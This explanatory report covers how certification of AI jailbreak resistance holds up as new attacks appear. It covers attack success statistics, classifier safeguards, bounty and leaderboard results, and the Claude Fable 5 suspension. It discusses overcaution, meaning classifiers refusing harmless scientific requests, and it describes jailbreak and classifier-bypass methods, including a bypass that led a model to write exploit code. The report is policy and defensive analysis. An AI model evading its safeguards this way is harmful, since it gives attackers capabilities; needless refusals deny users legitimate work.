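# Continuing compliance when new jailbreaks appear after an AI model is certified

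## Why a certified model can later fail the same standard

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. Developers train the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants to refuse requests for things like malware or instructions for making weapons. Testers then measure how often attackers can get an answer anyway. A regulator can make approval depend on the result, for example by requiring that no more than 1% of attacks succeed. But people keep inventing attacks after the approval, so a model that met the limit can later exceed it even though nobody has changed the model. Lawmakers then have to decide whether to require a new test, a fix by a deadline, a penalty, or some mix of these.

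### Jailbreaks, safeguards and attack success rates

A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal when the same added text works across many different requests, and non-universal when it works for only one or a few. The difference matters because an attacker with a universal jailbreak has to do the hard work only once.

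A safeguard is any measure that stops misuse of a model, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, checking accounts, or monitoring use. Many developers also add safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers they classify as harmful, so that an attacker has to defeat several systems at once. Safeguards that are tuned cautiously will also block some harmless requests.

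Jailbreak tests usually report the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden output. Two testers can get very different rates from the same model, partly because they allow different numbers of tries. Many studies count harmful requests instead of single attempts, and score a request as a success if any try at it works. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In an example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries, with no improvement in the attack itself.

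A certified model can also fail later because the new test uses a different judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks against three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. One technique succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only checked that the answer contained no refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when an AI judge scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read 50 of one model's responses and found that 31 had not answered the request. So a legal limit of "1%" means little unless the rule also specifies the judge, the list of requests and the number of tries. Success rates below are per attempt.

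### What a certificate records

Certification is a formal finding, by a regulator or an accredited body, that a product met a stated requirement when it was assessed. The international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines certification as an attestation by an independent third party, meaning a statement that "fulfilment of specified requirements" has been demonstrated. A note to the definition adds that the assurance carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own. Because the demonstration is in the past, a certificate for jailbreak resistance records a result against the attacks that the testers used on the day of the test.

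Certifiers have long known that products change over time. *Special Publication 2000-01*, a guide to the field from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes surveillance, the checks that keep an attestation valid over time. One form is recertification, in which the certifier repeats all or much of the original assessment at set intervals.

These tools were developed for mass-produced goods, where the worry is that manufacturing quality slips and later units are worse than earlier ones. With jailbreaks, every copy of the model may be identical to the one that passed, but attackers' knowledge has changed. Repeating the old test on the same model will give roughly the old result, so a regulator learns something new from recertification only if the testers use new attacks. NIST cautions that inspection results generally apply only to the items inspected, or to the lot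 from which the inspector drew the samples. In a jailbreak test, the lot is a collection of attacks, so a pass generally doesn't cover attacks outside it.

### How far a clean test reaches

Suppose that testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate p need not be zero, since a rare event can fail to turn up. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set that chance at 5%:

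(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. With 1,000 clean attempts, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.3%. With 100, they can only say that it is below 3%. A laboratory needs about 300 clean attempts to support a 1% limit.

The bound assumes that the attempts are independent, which a thousand small rewordings of one prompt are not. It also assumes that the attempts come from the same pool as the attacks the tester wants to draw a conclusion about. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its work on evaluation statistics, separates a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. A tester can use statistics to estimate the second from the first, but neither the fixed set nor the wider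 universe includes a technique that nobody had thought of at the time of the test.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate is an estimate, and that what it estimates depends on a threat model with three parts: what counts as success, how the harmful goals are distributed, and the conditions and method of the attack. A change of method therefore changes the quantity being estimated. If a laboratory made 100,000 attempts without a success instead of 1,000, it would lower the upper bound on the success rate to 0.003% for the original pool of attacks, but it would learn nothing about attacks outside that pool.

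### A model that passes in March and meets a new attack in October

Suppose a rule limits a model's attack success rate to 1%. In March, an accredited laboratory makes 1,000 attempts using the techniques then known. None succeeds, which puts the upper bound on the success rate at 0.3%, and the model is certified. In October, a researcher publishes a new technique that succeeds 60% of the time, although the developer hasn't changed the model since March.

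The laboratory saw no successes in March because the new technique was not in its pool, not because of bad luck. If the technique had made up even 5% of the laboratory's attempts, or 50 of them, the chance of all 50 failing would have been 0.4^50, far less than one in a billion billion.

Whether the model still complies depends on the share of attempts that use the new technique. If s is that share and r is the success rate of the old techniques, which is between 0 and 0.3%, the overall success rate is 0.60 × s + r × (1 − s). If 5% of attempts use the new technique, those attempts alone contribute 3 percentage points, which puts the model at about three times its limit.

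| Attacks in the October test | Overall success rate | Within the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| March techniques only | 0 to 0.3% | Yes |
| 1% use the new technique | 0.6% to 0.9% | Yes |
| 5% use the new technique | 3.0% to 3.3% | No |
| Half use the new technique | about 30% | No |
| New technique only | 60% | No |

The model is the same in every row. It crosses the limit once the new technique makes up somewhere between 1.2% and 1.7% of attempts. Whoever writes the rule has to choose which share to use, because measuring the model can't determine which one is right.

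If the rule freezes the March mix of attacks, the model will always pass, and the result will become less informative over time. If the rule follows the mix seen in real use, compliance depends on publicity, because a technique's share can jump the week after someone posts it online. A determined attacker uses whatever works rather than drawing from a mix. If a technique works 60% of the time, an attacker has a 94% chance of succeeding within three independent tries. That is a reason to score each technique separately and hold the model to its worst result. But a strict limit on the worst result could mean that no model qualifies, because AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

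The same problem arises when the developer issues a patch, a change to the model or its safeguards meant to stop a known attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of two families of attack, in which even the most successful version failed on some prompts that other versions could unlock. A developer who blocks only the version in the researcher's report may therefore reduce its success rate on the retest to zero while many prompts remain vulnerable to other versions. A rule that requires a fix also has to define how many versions the retest covers.

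### NIST's argument that no set of guardrails is final

A more thorough laboratory might have found the October technique in March. But in June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof, by its senior scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails (much the same as safeguards here) is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". *IEEE Security & Privacy* had published the paper in May.

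The proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which established that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. The proof uses a later version of the theorem by Gregory Chaitin.

1. Take all the prompts that a policy forbids. There are infinitely many, since anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
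2. Take a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it.
3. Pick a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
4. Now write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts the statement. This program has to contain the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits, plus some fixed text. For large n it is much shorter than n bits.
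5. If the program ever output such an x, a short program would have produced a prompt that no short program can produce. That is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts the statement, although it is true of infinitely many prompts.

A second theorem deals with real models, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, but Vassilev points out that there are too many for any organization to test them all.

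Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof lacks a step needed to get from the theorem to a successful jailbreak. The theorem concerns a truth about a prompt's complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs it) that the checker cannot verify. That truth is not about whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. A filter can block a prompt without proving anything about its complexity. For example, a filter that blocked every prompt would be perfectly robust, though useless.

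Other sources support the practical conclusion better. CNAS gives an engineering reason: a model learns the boundary between acceptable and harmful requests from examples, and because no model generalizes perfectly from examples, part of the boundary remains open to attack. The testers' record also supports the conclusion. The NIST argument, even if it holds in full, shows only that prompts that get through exist. It doesn't give their success rate or estimate the cost and time needed to find one, and a regulator needs those numbers to set a limit or a deadline.

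*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper who must approve computer programs written by an AI assistant. For a rule of the form "never do this", the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until it happens, but no procedure can confirm compliance for every program that complies. Jailbreak testing is similarly one-sided, because a single successful jailbreak proves that a model is vulnerable, but no number of failed attempts proves that it is not. Pérez-Acle states that these are worst-case theorems, which give no probability of harm and do not imply that deployed systems fail. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstacle was adversarial rather than typical, which is only modestly reassuring here because jailbreakers are adversaries.

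NIST assumes that new vulnerabilities will appear, so it recommends that developers keep red teams searching for attacks before real attackers find them, update the guardrails after each discovery, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev argues that updating is worthwhile because a prompt that beat the old guardrails may fail against the new ones. The aim is to make the next attack require more resources than attackers have. A certifier can check that a developer is searching for attacks, updating its guardrails and ready to recover, even though it cannot verify that a model will resist every future attack.

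### A duty judged at approval and a duty that continues

Whether the October technique puts the developer in breach depends on the date as of which the law assesses compliance. For some duties, that is the day of approval. If the rule requires the model to pass the approved test before going on sale, the example model did so in March, and nothing in October can undo that. The new technique could matter only as evidence about March, for instance if it was already circulating among specialists and the developer ought to have known of it. Lawyers often judge what a developer ought to have known by the state of the art, the best technical knowledge available at a given date.

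Other duties continue after approval, and their wording determines when a new jailbreak puts the developer in breach. If a rule requires the jailbreak success rate to stay below 1% at all times, on a test that includes new techniques, the developer may be in breach on the day a technique appears, perhaps before hearing of it. If the rule instead requires the developer to watch for new attacks and fix them within, say, 30 days, the developer is in breach only if the vulnerability is still open after the deadline. Whether or not the developer has breached a duty, the issuing body can, in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, suspend or withdraw the certificate because the product no longer meets the requirements. It doesn't need to find anyone at fault.

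Existing laws and recent cases can be compared by their answers to three questions:

1. When must the model be tested again?
2. How fast must the developer close a hole?
3. Is the later-found attack itself a violation?

Under a fixed schedule, the example model may not be retested for years. A rule that requires retesting only when the product changes would never apply, because the product has not changed. Only a rule that requires retesting when new attacks appear would lead to a retest in October. How quickly the model must be fixed ought to depend on what the technique unlocks and who can use it, neither of which is measured by the 60% success rate. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went offline in June 2026 after a reported jailbreak, the US government had no standing process for judging this, according to CNAS. A legislature can order a fix without treating the attack as proof that the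 developer broke the law, or it can penalize the failure itself, which makes the developer bear the risk that other people will discover new attacks.

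## How jailbreak test results aged in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published tests of a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025 and again in January 2026, so we can see how a good result aged. The safeguard is a set of classifiers trained on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content is allowed and which is forbidden. In the 2025 design, one classifier read the user's request, and another read the answer as the model produced it and cut the answer off if it looked harmful.

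### A year of Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a guarded model and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To win, a participant had to use a single approach to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and the researchers' central estimate is 4,720. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six in similar detail.

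Those attackers faced a prototype that refused many harmless requests. Anthropic then trained a more practical version, which raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test, this version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. Only the prototype had withstood 3,000 hours of human attack, so a certificate that quoted the paper's two headline figures, 3,000 hours and 0.38%, side by side would mislead readers.

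Soon afterwards Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public as a challenge, and some entrants got past its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports more failures in attacks on the 2025 design and three successors, this time with eight questions. It classes a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

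| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, answered all eight | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt for the comparison | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first screen, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| January 2026 production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

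The four jailbreaks that fully defeated the 2025 design took an average of 27 hours each to find. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the January 2026 version, and the one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find.

The newest version's clean result, no complete jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. Attackers on the 2025 design found four in 695,000 attempts, or about one per 174,000. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.14 on average, so a system no better than the old one would have a 32% chance (e^(−1.14)) of the same result. The count of high-risk jailbreaks is somewhat better evidence. At the old rate, attackers would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Both calculations generously assume independent attempts and equally skilled attackers.

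The result also depends on how "universal jailbreak" is defined. Cunningham and colleagues define it as a jailbreak that consistently works on a majority of the target questions, but they report that nobody found one that got answers to all eight. The single high-risk jailbreak got answers to at least six, so the January system might have failed under a rule that used their definition.

Attackers in the bounty program for the third system in the table found no jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. According to a footnote, however, experts working outside the program found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The same system could therefore pass or fail depending on whom the certifier hired. AISI published a stronger automated attack in February 2026, a month after the paper appeared and too late for Anthropic's bounty hunters to have read about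 it.

Getting past a classifier doesn't always give the attacker a fully capable model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Given the difference between the two attacks, the researchers warn that attackers can probably find new jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

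### Defenses that were weak from the start

Some results that seem to have aged came from tests that were poor to begin with. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on 12 published defenses, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

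The original evaluations mostly used a fixed list of known attacks, or general-purpose attack programs with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attackers, who study a defense, see what fails and revise the attack until something works. Against two of the prompt-injection defenses, a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The team also ran a competition with over 500 people, who succeeded in every scenario they attempted, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none of them.

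The researchers say that they needed no new scientific idea and that existing approaches, applied with care, were enough. A certificate based on the original near-zero figures would therefore have been unreliable on the day it was issued. This affects what a developer ought to have known. In the example of the model that passes in March, the October technique did not yet exist at the time of the test, whereas a competent laboratory could have found the weakness in these 12 defenses at the outset. If regulators accept tests against fixed lists of attacks, many of the attacks that later look new will be ones that could have been tried earlier but were not.

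Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, so they gave their attackers ample computing power and did not measure how hard each defense was to break.

### GPT-5.5: two tests with opposite results

AISI measures jailbreaking effort in hours of expert work. Xander Davies of AISI (2025) reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. The gains were uneven across types of harmful content. Obtaining help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while obtaining other harmful content took 10 minutes. Davies also found that a model's general capability predicted little about its resistance to jailbreaks, and attributed differences in resistance to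 how much developers had invested in safeguards.

In April 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

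A second test came about two months later. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, ran 1,500 attacks against GPT-5.5 in the week of June 29. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Security Leaderboard* that they found no universal jailbreak in any of five areas of misuse, including cyberattacks.

OpenAI's updates may have worked, but FAR.AI's test doesn't establish that. FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, which don't adjust to the model under attack, while AISI's experts had six hours to work on this particular model. GPT-5.5 might also have passed FAR.AI's test before the updates. Checking the fix would require repeating AISI's own attack on the updated model, then giving the experts another few hours to look for a way around the update. A law that requires a fix should give the tester who found the vulnerability access to the corrected version, and should not count the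 fix as complete until that retest has happened.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced human attacker. They eliminated weak candidates with small tests and ran only the remaining ones on the full set of 360 requests.

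| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random tries | In 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

In its simplest form, the expected cost of finding a working candidate is c/q, where c is the cost of testing one candidate and q is the share of candidates that work. For Grok 4.5, q is 6.3%, so an attacker picking at random would need about 16 candidates on average. FAR.AI's calculation also corrects for candidates that largely duplicate each other. When no candidate works, q is unknown and the tester can give only a lower bound on the cost, just as n attempts without a success give only an upper bound of 3/n on the success rate. The $14,000 figure is a lower bound of this kind, and FAR.AI's announcement,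 *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes it as "not a certificate of safety".

The cost of finding a working jailbreak gives a regulator some indication of how soon the next one will appear, but a success rate does not. The technique in the October example succeeds 60% of the time whether its inventor needed an afternoon or a year to find it. The cost falls when access becomes cheaper or when attackers get better at choosing candidates, and a regulator could see it fall from one test to the next before anyone breaks the model. Using cost also avoids having to decide what share of attempts should use the new technique, because an attacker needs only one attempt to work.

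But the effort needed to jailbreak a model can suddenly drop to almost nothing. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak and posts it online, others can use it without repeating the search. From then on, the effort the original search took is a poor measure of the model's safety, which now depends on how fast the developer blocks the jailbreak.

The cost to break a model also depends heavily on the attacker's skill. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the candidates the expert chose were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of those chosen at random. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. If each candidate costs the same to test, the expert would find a jailbreak for about a twelfth of the cost of random selection on Grok and about a twenty-sixth on Gemini. A law that set a minimum cost to break would therefore have to specify the attacker and the toolkit, just as a limit on the success rate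 has to specify the judge and the number of tries.

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. Under this standard, developers should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak from a defined set reliably produces usable help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues designed the standard so that developers can meet it with publicly described methods that several competitors already use. That makes it attractive to lawmakers, because a developer who fails it can hardly argue that better methods were unknown.

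Passing means much less, because the standard excludes attacks that search for a weakness by repeatedly querying the model, including the one AISI published in February. Running them across so many tests would cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. The standard can therefore identify poorly defended models but cannot rank the well-defended ones. FAR.AI plans to revise it as attacks and defenses change, so a certificate would need to name the version the model met.

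A developer's next release can also be less vulnerable in some areas and more vulnerable in others. The jailbreaks the expert chose included 10 universal ones for biological misuse of Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. A result for one version or area of misuse doesn't necessarily hold for another.

### Repeated testing in public

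FAR.AI's figures come from two weeks in the summer of 2026. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, is closer to continuous monitoring. Gray Swan runs new releases through its own benchmarks and keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in training data. It also collects new attacks from public competitions it holds.

As of early December 2026, the chance that a single attempt obtained help with chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. All three models, released in November, would fail a 1% limit on these tests. A successful attempt need not be a universal jailbreak, so these rates don't contradict FAR.AI's finding that some models had no universal jailbreaks.

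In the competition of November 16 to 27, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, broke any model. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

New attacks keep a test informative but make its results harder to compare over time. If attacks on a model succeed 1% of the time in June and 3% in December, the model may have changed, the attacks may have improved, or the contestants may have been more skilled. A regulator can narrow down the cause by running the old and new attacks on the same day. If the old attacks still succeed 1% of the time, the safeguards have held steady and attackers have improved. If the old attacks succeed more often than before, the developer has probably weakened the safeguards.

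### Anthropic's pause on new releases

A safeguard can also become inadequate without any new attack if the model behind it becomes more dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches and is separate from the six-week delay to the company's next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay.

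Anthropic's classifiers had a nearly clean record in January. Amodei's explanation implies that the required level had since risen, because a successful jailbreak of a more capable model gives the attacker more help. It doesn't imply that the classifiers had become easier to beat. A fixed legal limit, such as 1%, would not reflect this change. However, Anthropic judged its classifiers against its own standard, and an outsider cannot tell from Amodei's statement how far they fell short or what result would end the pause.

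### How well fixes hold

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which reports jailbreaks to developers. The two argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report what they find, so some of the delay in fixing a jailbreak may come before the developer starts work.

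The time needed for the repair is less clear. Sharma and colleagues designed Constitutional Classifiers for quick updates. Anthropic can amend the rules, have a language model write new training examples, and retrain. In principle, this spares the company from collecting thousands of real attacks first. But later jailbreaks exploited a weakness in the 2025 design itself, and Anthropic responded by replacing it. The production version appeared a year after the original paper. A single deadline for all fixes would suit some of them badly, because 30 days could be reasonable for retraining a classifier on a reported attack but quite unrealistic for a redesign.

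The evidence on whether a fix stops variants is better, and much of it is discouraging. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have blocked the exact jailbreaks in circulation, so they rarely copied public ones word for word. They instead rebuilt the underlying ideas in new forms, and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two leading models. The developers of three of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had trained their models on known attacks, hoping the resistance would extend to new ones, but it did not extend far enough. These findings fit the earlier evidence that after one version of an attack is blocked, related versions can still work on many prompts.

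Sharma and colleagues report a more hopeful result. Their improved classifiers blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test that included some attempts of a kind absent from the training data, so training can generalize to some extent. But when human attackers spent long enough on classifiers of the same general design, they found 13 high-risk jailbreaks. A retest after a fix should therefore include people who are trying to get around the fix.

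Making a classifier more cautious is the easiest way to stop an attack quickly, but it also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic reduced this overblocking over the year. The practical version from 2025 added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or 3,800 refusals per million requests. The January 2026 version refused 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial, or 500 requests per million, some of which were presumably justified. It also needed about a fortieth of the computing power of the single combined classifier in the first table.

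A chemist or biologist may be refused far more often than the 0.05% average, because one component of the January system, tested on its own, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. Better design lowered the refusal rate over a year, but a developer with a few days to comply may have little choice but to block more requests. If a regulator checks only the attack success rate after an urgent fix, the developer can pass by refusing legitimate scientists, so the retest should also measure refusals of harmless requests in the affected field.

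## Claude Fable 5: withdrawn over a jailbreak and reinstated

In June 2026 Anthropic took a new model, Claude Fable 5, offline three days after it went on sale, because the US government had imposed export controls on it over a reported jailbreak. The United States had no certification for jailbreak resistance, so the model held no certificate and nobody could say that it had stopped meeting a standard. Anthropic had published detailed test results at launch, but outsiders then found an attack that those tests had missed. The government acted on that attack without agreed criteria for how serious an attack must be to justify a withdrawal, or for what would count as a fix.

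### What testers knew at launch

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of vetted partners who defend critical software. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. When they flag a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and warned that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible.

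The safeguards mattered because the model behind them was so capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit for known Firefox flaws in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. An attacker who fully bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would gain roughly that difference in capability.

The system card includes the UK AISI's summary of its attacks on Fable 5. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, on topics such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack in a row, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. AISI called these results interim. It also warned against using the time the attacks took to measure the safeguards'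 strength, because its testers had to adapt their methods to a new kind of task.

Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Both accounts can be true, because the system card strictly defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all hacking tasks at once, including long ones such as breaking into a target system. AISI had not found one that did this. The launch announcement was more careful. It said that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks", meaning tasks in which the model acts over many steps, and that AISI had made progress towards one. Anthropic left out both qualifications on June 12. Under CNAS's looser definition, AISI's first jailbreak may already have been universal for single questions, but AISI didn't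 say how many questions it worked on.

Other testers had less success, although many of them weren't attacking Fable 5 itself. In a public bounty program that targeted Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, people made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each for a single simple task. None of the 2,000 submissions to a private program on Fable 5 succeeded, which by the rule of three puts the upper bound on the success rate for attacks of that kind at 0.15%. Anthropic acknowledged that participants couldn't automate their attacks through its programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting an existing jailbreak to the launch safeguards and used it to make Opus 4.8 exploit a Firefox flaw.

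Anthropic wrote that it expected the classifiers to hold for several days of continuous attack by top experts. By that estimate, a jailbreak in the first week was quite possible.

### From Amazon's report to the suspension

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in the days after its release and found a way past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

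On Friday, June 12, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. A source at the company told Axios that the administration called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and set a 90-minute deadline. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to both models.

The letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting the models, but did not ban them outright. It was an "is-informed" letter, which applies such a requirement to a named company and a particular item, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). US export rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, so the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had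 no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover. Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions but threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the talks ended on Tuesday without an agreement. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. That day's letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could approve its users one by one. Commerce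 lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after about 18 days offline.

### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's account the weekend after the order. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Anthropic said that the bypass was narrow, that weaker models could do the same things, and that it had been given almost no time.

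Nobody disputes that Amazon got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards were meant to block. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Several could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model.

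Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and largely agreed with Anthropic. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), she says that the researchers used only publicly known flaws and flaws they had planted in code themselves. She thought the government had misread the research. According to Fortune (2026), she considered the jailbreak easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using the technique. More than a hundred security experts called for the government to rescind the order, according to Techzine.

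This evidence establishes that what Amazon demonstrated was not dangerous, but it reveals less about what else the technique might have unlocked. A test that eight models all pass is too easy to show whether Fable 5 was using the skill that separates it from them. A better check would be to try the technique on a task that Mythos 5 usually completes and Opus 4.8 usually fails, such as the Firefox exploits. A success rate of about 9% for Fable 5 would mean that the bypass had unlocked little of that skill, while a rate near 88% would mean that the safeguards had failed where they mattered most. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but it did not report a result of this kind in its post.

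Anthropic's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones and, as a "safety margin," some that are probably harmless. A bypass can therefore be real but minor if it only unblocks requests within this margin. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and in its view Amazon's technique only reached requests there, where the answers help with routine defensive work. But a tester who counts every normally blocked request that gets an answer would score the technique as a successful jailbreak. If a legal limit used that count, a developer could improve its result without making the model safer, by blocking fewer harmless requests.

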